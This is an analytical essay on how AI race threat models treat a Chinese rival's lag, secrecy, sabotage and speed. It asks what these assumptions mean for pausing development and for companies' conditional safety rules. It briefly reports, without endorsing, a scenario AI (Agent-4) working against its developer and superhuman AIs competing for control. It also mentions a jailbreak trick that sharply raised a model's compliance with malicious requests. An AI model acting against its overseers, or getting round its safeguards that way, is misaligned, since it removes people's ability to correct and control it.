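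Other sources have interests too. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated the 3 per cent figure four days after Bloomberg Intelligence published it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and its finding about GLM-5.3 supported its own earlier warning that such abilities would spread. But reporting that a rival reproduced its best-known skill in five months does not flatter Anthropic, which makes the finding more credible.

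In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published on 4 December 2026, Qian observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind over the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian attributes this to anxiety and a habit of mistaking Chinese plans for achievements. The criticism is only partly fair, because a country can be behind and catching up at once, as the British institute found China to be on cyber tasks between 2025 and mid-2026.

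tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that the lag shows how far apart the two countries are while both are racing. For anyone deciding whether American companies could afford to slow down, they argue, it matters more how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from American models and chips.

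## Assumptions about rivals in AI threat models, 2024 to 2026

Debates over whether American AI companies can safely slow down usually involve a threat model in which a Chinese rival is close behind the American leader. Three influential threat models appeared in 2025 and 2026. Each includes assumptions about how far behind the rival is, how it makes progress, what it wants, how well it can hide and how fast it can turn a better model into military power. They differ on several of these points.

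### DeepCent and the stolen model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. They presented it as a best guess, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and warned that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

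In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain in mid-2026. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The Chinese leader, who had distrusted software companies, then commits to the AI race. He starts merging the country's best researchers into one group around DeepCent and builds it a vast data centre at a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's newest model. By August DeepCent is two months behind.

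The forecast of a six-month gap was good, as CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall in July 2026. The forecast of how China would get there has been less accurate so far. In November 2026 the leading Chinese developers were still separate companies, each looking for its own chips. The story also leaves out distillation through ordinary customer accounts.

The story comes close to mirror-imaging in its account of China's goals. China "comes to many of the same conclusions" as Washington, namely that small differences in AI will soon mean critical gaps in military power. The two sides are much less equal in secrecy. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, but US cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft do little damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. The story does not explain how the Americans know how far behind DeepCent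 is, although their most important decision depends on it.

That decision comes when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its latest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to shelve it. Opponents reply that DeepCent is "just two months behind", so a pause could give China the lead.

Their reply treats the lag as the time DeepCent would need to catch up, which the story's own figures only partly support. In August DeepCent is moving at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power, and China has just lost its last spy at OpenBrain. At that pace, DeepCent would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's August level. It might need only two if its research sped up as its models improved, as OpenBrain's had.

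The safety team wanted OpenBrain to go back to its previous model, Agent-3, which in June had already made the company's research on algorithms ten times faster. DeepCent got the same speed-up from its own AI in August. OpenBrain would have lost part of its lead, but it could probably have kept working at least as fast as DeepCent.

### Can rivals see each other's projects?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that major AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They argue that a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage might begin with spying and cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither should try to dominate. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured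 AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM can deter only if each side can see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single national project would be "easily observed by satellite". A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. In that respect a data centre is more like Biopreparat, whose factories could have been making vaccines, than a Soviet missile site, which analysts could recognise once they had seen the test ranges.

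AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of how the United States could misread China's AI programme. China might stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials might mistake the stockpile for a dash to superintelligence and sabotage it, and China might retaliate. American officials could also miss a real advance, because a Chinese laboratory might find a much better algorithm or model design and nobody watching its buildings would notice.

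The article raises other difficulties. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, and many laboratories work at several sites. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its results, so it may itself increase tension. A government that expects sabotage also has a reason to make its programme look backward. According to AI Frontiers, China currently has the easier job, because security at American laboratories is lax and the Chinese state has a freer hand against foreign spies. However, many Chinese companies publish their models.

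Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want states to develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. Their argument doesn't require perfect visibility, since a fair chance of discovery might deter a government, but it does depend on sabotage working. In *AI 2027*, sabotage fails against a hardened, disconnected data centre. Nobody has tested either assumption about sabotage on a project of that size.

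### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. If Washington stops chip smuggling, restricts renting chips abroad and curbs distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If it does not, Chinese models will be only a few months behind, and China may benefit more by putting them to use faster. Anthropic estimated that Chinese models were "at least several months" behind at the time of publication, and called such estimates uncertain.

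Anthropic's argument assumes that compute is the bottleneck. It cites an analysis in which the total processing performance of Huawei's chip output is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study in which tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation.

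A 24-month lead would be well beyond any lag in Epoch AI's series, which averaged seven months and never exceeded 14, with chip controls in force throughout. Such a lead is still possible because Washington closed some of the loopholes only in late 2026. But this explanation is too flexible, since a long lag could be taken as evidence that the controls work and a short one as evidence that they leak. The best evidence against it would be a lag that stayed at around seven months for a year or two after both routes had closed.

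Anthropic also treats Chinese testimony unevenly. It accepts the word of executives who say that chip shortages hold them back, but suggests that officials who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy. The officials may well be doing that, but executives who want to buy American chips also have a motive to influence it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, attacked the paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He defined dogmatism as "an unfounded confidence in asserted opinions not based in fact". The charge fits some of the paper's claims better than others, but it is too harsh for the paper as a whole, which answers the objection that scarcity spurs innovation and concedes that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data.

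One of the weaker claims is that a regime could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". The paper's evidence is that the Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks, but this does not show how long it took to make them useful. A hacking tool might be ready in weeks, but a drone swarm also needs drones and crews who have practised with them. Germany first fired the V-2 at London almost two years after the missile's first successful long flight. In *AI 2027* the Pentagon adopts AI slowly because of its own bureaucracy, and it is not obvious why the Chinese military would be so much quicker.

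Anthropic and Hendrycks also disagree about what Beijing would do if it fell far behind. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression and make China readier to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in that position to attack its rival's data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find reasons to doubt this, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They still think a government might risk an attack if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

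| Assumption about the rival | *AI 2027* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Six months in mid-2026, two by August 2027 | Close enough for each side to fear the other | At least several months, possibly 12–24 by 2028 |
| Route | Smuggled and older chips, a state-led merger, theft | Large data centres | Smuggled and rented chips, distillation |
| Goals | The same race as Washington, from mid-2026 | To stop any rival from dominating | AI leadership, for repression and military power |
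| Secrecy | The Chinese project is much better protected than the American one | Neither side can hide a major project | Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private |
| Military use | A lead of six months might be decisive | Superintelligence could bring a monopoly on power | New capabilities reach the field in weeks |

The secrecy entry for Anthropic already needs a qualification. Two months after the paper appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model.

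### Is China racing to general AI?

All three documents assume that Beijing wants the most powerful AI, or soon will, about as much as Washington does. Ding, Kyle Chan and Alvin Graylin, a former head of the electronics company HTC in China, think Washington is projecting its own ambitions onto Beijing. They think the Chinese government is more interested in getting AI used throughout the economy than in being first to general AI, which would match people at most mental tasks. China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets for use, including 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Ding has also argued from economic history that great powers gained more from spreading a major technology widely than from inventing it first.

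Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they do not yet see as much secrecy or control of technology as in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind. The American government has not raced consistently either, since it now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

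People on the other side of the dispute cite statements by Chinese founders. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 also includes general AI. Anthropic adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement does not settle whether China aimed to be first to general AI, because a country could become the most influential by selling cheap, adequate models everywhere.

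The two sides are partly talking about different people. A founder can want general AI while the government wants better factories, and then it matters who controls the chips. A government racing to build general AI would probably buy every good chip it could and give most of them to its strongest laboratory, as happens in *AI 2027*. Beijing has instead discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and left Moonshot and Z.AI to rent computing power abroad. That is fairly good evidence against a state-led race up to late 2026. It is weak evidence about the aims of the companies, which were training models with around three trillion parameters.

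Open publication is weaker evidence, because companies also publish models to win customers. A sudden end to publication would be more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working secretly on a bomb.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Garthoff had a similar worry about American forecasts of Soviet missiles.

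### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these rules depend on what other developers do.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy once allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. A new version, adopted in February 2026, tied delays in development to whether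 Anthropic believed it had a significant lead.

There is a serious argument for these clauses. If only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. But under each clause, the company itself estimates a rival's capability, and its own obligations shrink if it judges the rival to be close or careless. The US Air Force was in a similar position when it forecast Soviet missiles while asking for missiles of its own. A self-interested estimate may still be right, but outsiders should want to see the evidence.

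The evidence is best when the rival has released its model, as OpenAI's clause requires, because anyone can then test it. Anthropic reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025. The test is much stronger evidence than the count, because a laboratory can run safety tests without publishing the results.

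Testers also need clear thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous. A company that lacks them for its own models will struggle to judge a competitor's. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that companies had not always defined these thresholds well. For example, xAI had named the benchmarks it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response.

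Anthropic's newer clause is harder to apply because a company's lead depends on its rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic can only guess what those are. Its judgement on this point is something like an intelligence estimate, made without an intelligence service's means of gathering information.

These clauses also apply to domestic rivals, which are often the closest. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors start three to nine months behind it. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) narrows this gap because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by early 2026. It places two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027.

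Domestic rivals are easier to watch than foreign ones. Researchers change jobs, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. But domestic rivals are also closer behind, so a company one month ahead of its American competitor will lose its lead if it pauses alone for six months, even if every Chinese developer is a year behind. If a law made all American companies pause together, the time they could pause without losing the lead would depend on the Chinese lag instead.

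### What a six-month delay would cost

Suppose that Washington makes every American company stop developing stronger models for six months to work on safety, and that Chinese companies carry on. If the lag is nine months, this looks affordable, because three months of the lead will be left. If it is four, the Chinese companies will apparently be two months ahead when the Americans start again. Both conclusions assume that the Chinese companies will progress at the pace the Americans had before they stopped. Without that assumption:

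lead left = lag − (length of delay × follower's speed)

The follower's speed is 1 if it matches the leader's earlier pace, and the lead is in months of progress at that pace.

| Speed of Chinese companies | American lead after the delay, if the lag was 4 months | If it was 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half the earlier American pace | 1 month | 6 months |
| The same pace | 2 months behind | 3 months |
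| One and a half times the pace | 5 months behind | None |

During the delay, a follower working at half the leader's normal pace would not catch up even from four months behind, while one working at one and a half times that pace would close a nine-month gap. An official who knows only the size of the lag therefore cannot tell whether the leader would still be ahead after the delay.

The delay might also change how fast Chinese companies progress. Those that depend on distillation would probably slow down as they approached the American level, because they would have no newer American models to copy, while those that depend mainly on their own research would not. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer wanted to know how much of China's capability is homegrown.

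Hidden models complicate matters further, because evaluators measure the lag between released models. A better estimate would be:

true lag = measured lag + leader's unreleased progress − follower's unreleased progress

If the measured lag is four months but the Americans have an unreleased model six weeks ahead of their best public one, the true lag is five and a half months, and at equal speeds a six-month delay would leave the two sides almost level. Anthropic reportedly had Mythos Preview for about six weeks before announcing it. If the measured lag is nine months but a Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model four months better than its public one, the true lag is five months. The same delay would then be slightly riskier than in the first case, even though the measured lag made it look much safer. American officials could ask their own companies about unreleased models, but they would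 need spies or inspectors to learn about Chinese ones.

The loss also depends on what the companies stop doing. If they keep training new models and delay only the release, they lose customers but not capability. Another factor is how much harm a rival could do with a short lead. Being two months behind is a disaster if a new model becomes a decisive weapon within weeks, but only a nuisance if that takes years. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

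Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that America should race partly to build a lead that it could later "cash in" by spending extra time on safety. Anthropic likewise thinks that a close race would push companies to skip precautions. This argument is weak because it depends on somebody choosing to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

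### The lag as time for defenders

Defenders can also use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare for a dangerous capability before a rival has it. Anthropic's selective release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave some defenders a head start. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers, who had access, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks, appeared in August, so these defenders had about four months to prepare.

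If a company delays a new model's release for safety reasons, defenders have less time to use it before a rival catches up, unless they are exempt from the delay. If the company withholds the model from everyone for six months and its rival is nine months behind, defenders get three months with it. If the rival is four months behind, it will have the capability two months before defenders do. If defenders got access immediately while the public waited, they would have the full nine months in the first case and four in the second.

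The relevant lag here is for the particular capability. Defenders who had relied on scaling01's forecast of March 2027 for general ability would have been about seven months late.

Defenders have different deadlines for different attackers. The Chinese government might be able to use a model as soon as a Chinese laboratory finishes it, while criminals elsewhere may have to wait until the laboratory publishes the parameters. Even a long deadline helps only if organisations install the repairs, and many take months to update their software.

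### A separate office to watch rivals

Hastings-Woodhouse considered what would happen if the US government merged the country's work on general AI into a single project. She proposed that a separate body, perhaps in the Defense Department, should gather intelligence on rivals' progress, mainly China's. It could monitor data centres' electricity use, estimate how many chips escape the export controls, and track the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It would also prepare detailed plans for crises, such as China reaching general AI first or stealing an American model.

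One of those plans is for an American pause. If the project stopped because of a catastrophic risk, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the government tell China, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and try to negotiate a treaty. This changes the calculation in the delay example, because a rival that believed the warning might slow down too.

She wanted the office kept apart from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She drew this lesson from the Manhattan Project, some of whose scientists came to believe that false assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project reckless. The history supports her only in part. By late 1944 the Alsos mission had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left when he learned this, was a rare exception. But analysts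 underestimated Soviet progress before 1949.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wrote that Western observers had historically overestimated Chinese AI progress, citing the panic over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. She notes that later analysis found R1's performance predictable from existing trends, and that the reported training cost was in dispute. Her source for the claim about performance is an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. His argument may be right, but a source without a stake in the matter would be better.

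The same episode can support the opposite claim. AI Frontiers quotes a report that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading American developers, professed surprise at R1. Those surprised by the model's quality had underestimated DeepSeek. Within days, many of them overestimated it by mistaking 5.6 million dollars for the whole cost of its success.

In a small sample of cases, commentators tended to overestimate China just after an impressive release, and to underestimate beforehand what it could do with restricted equipment. Axios announced the end of America's lead the day after Kimi K3 appeared, but within a week government testers found a large gap in cyber skills. Many people did not expect a Chinese 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023 or a prototype EUV machine in 2025. There are too few cases to show which error is more common, and many of the judgements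 were too vague to score.

The people who build AI have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress, but they are also the most likely to recognise an unfamiliar method that works, as the fuel expert Lubbock did with liquid-fuel rockets in 1943. An office designed only to prevent exaggeration could therefore make underestimation worse.
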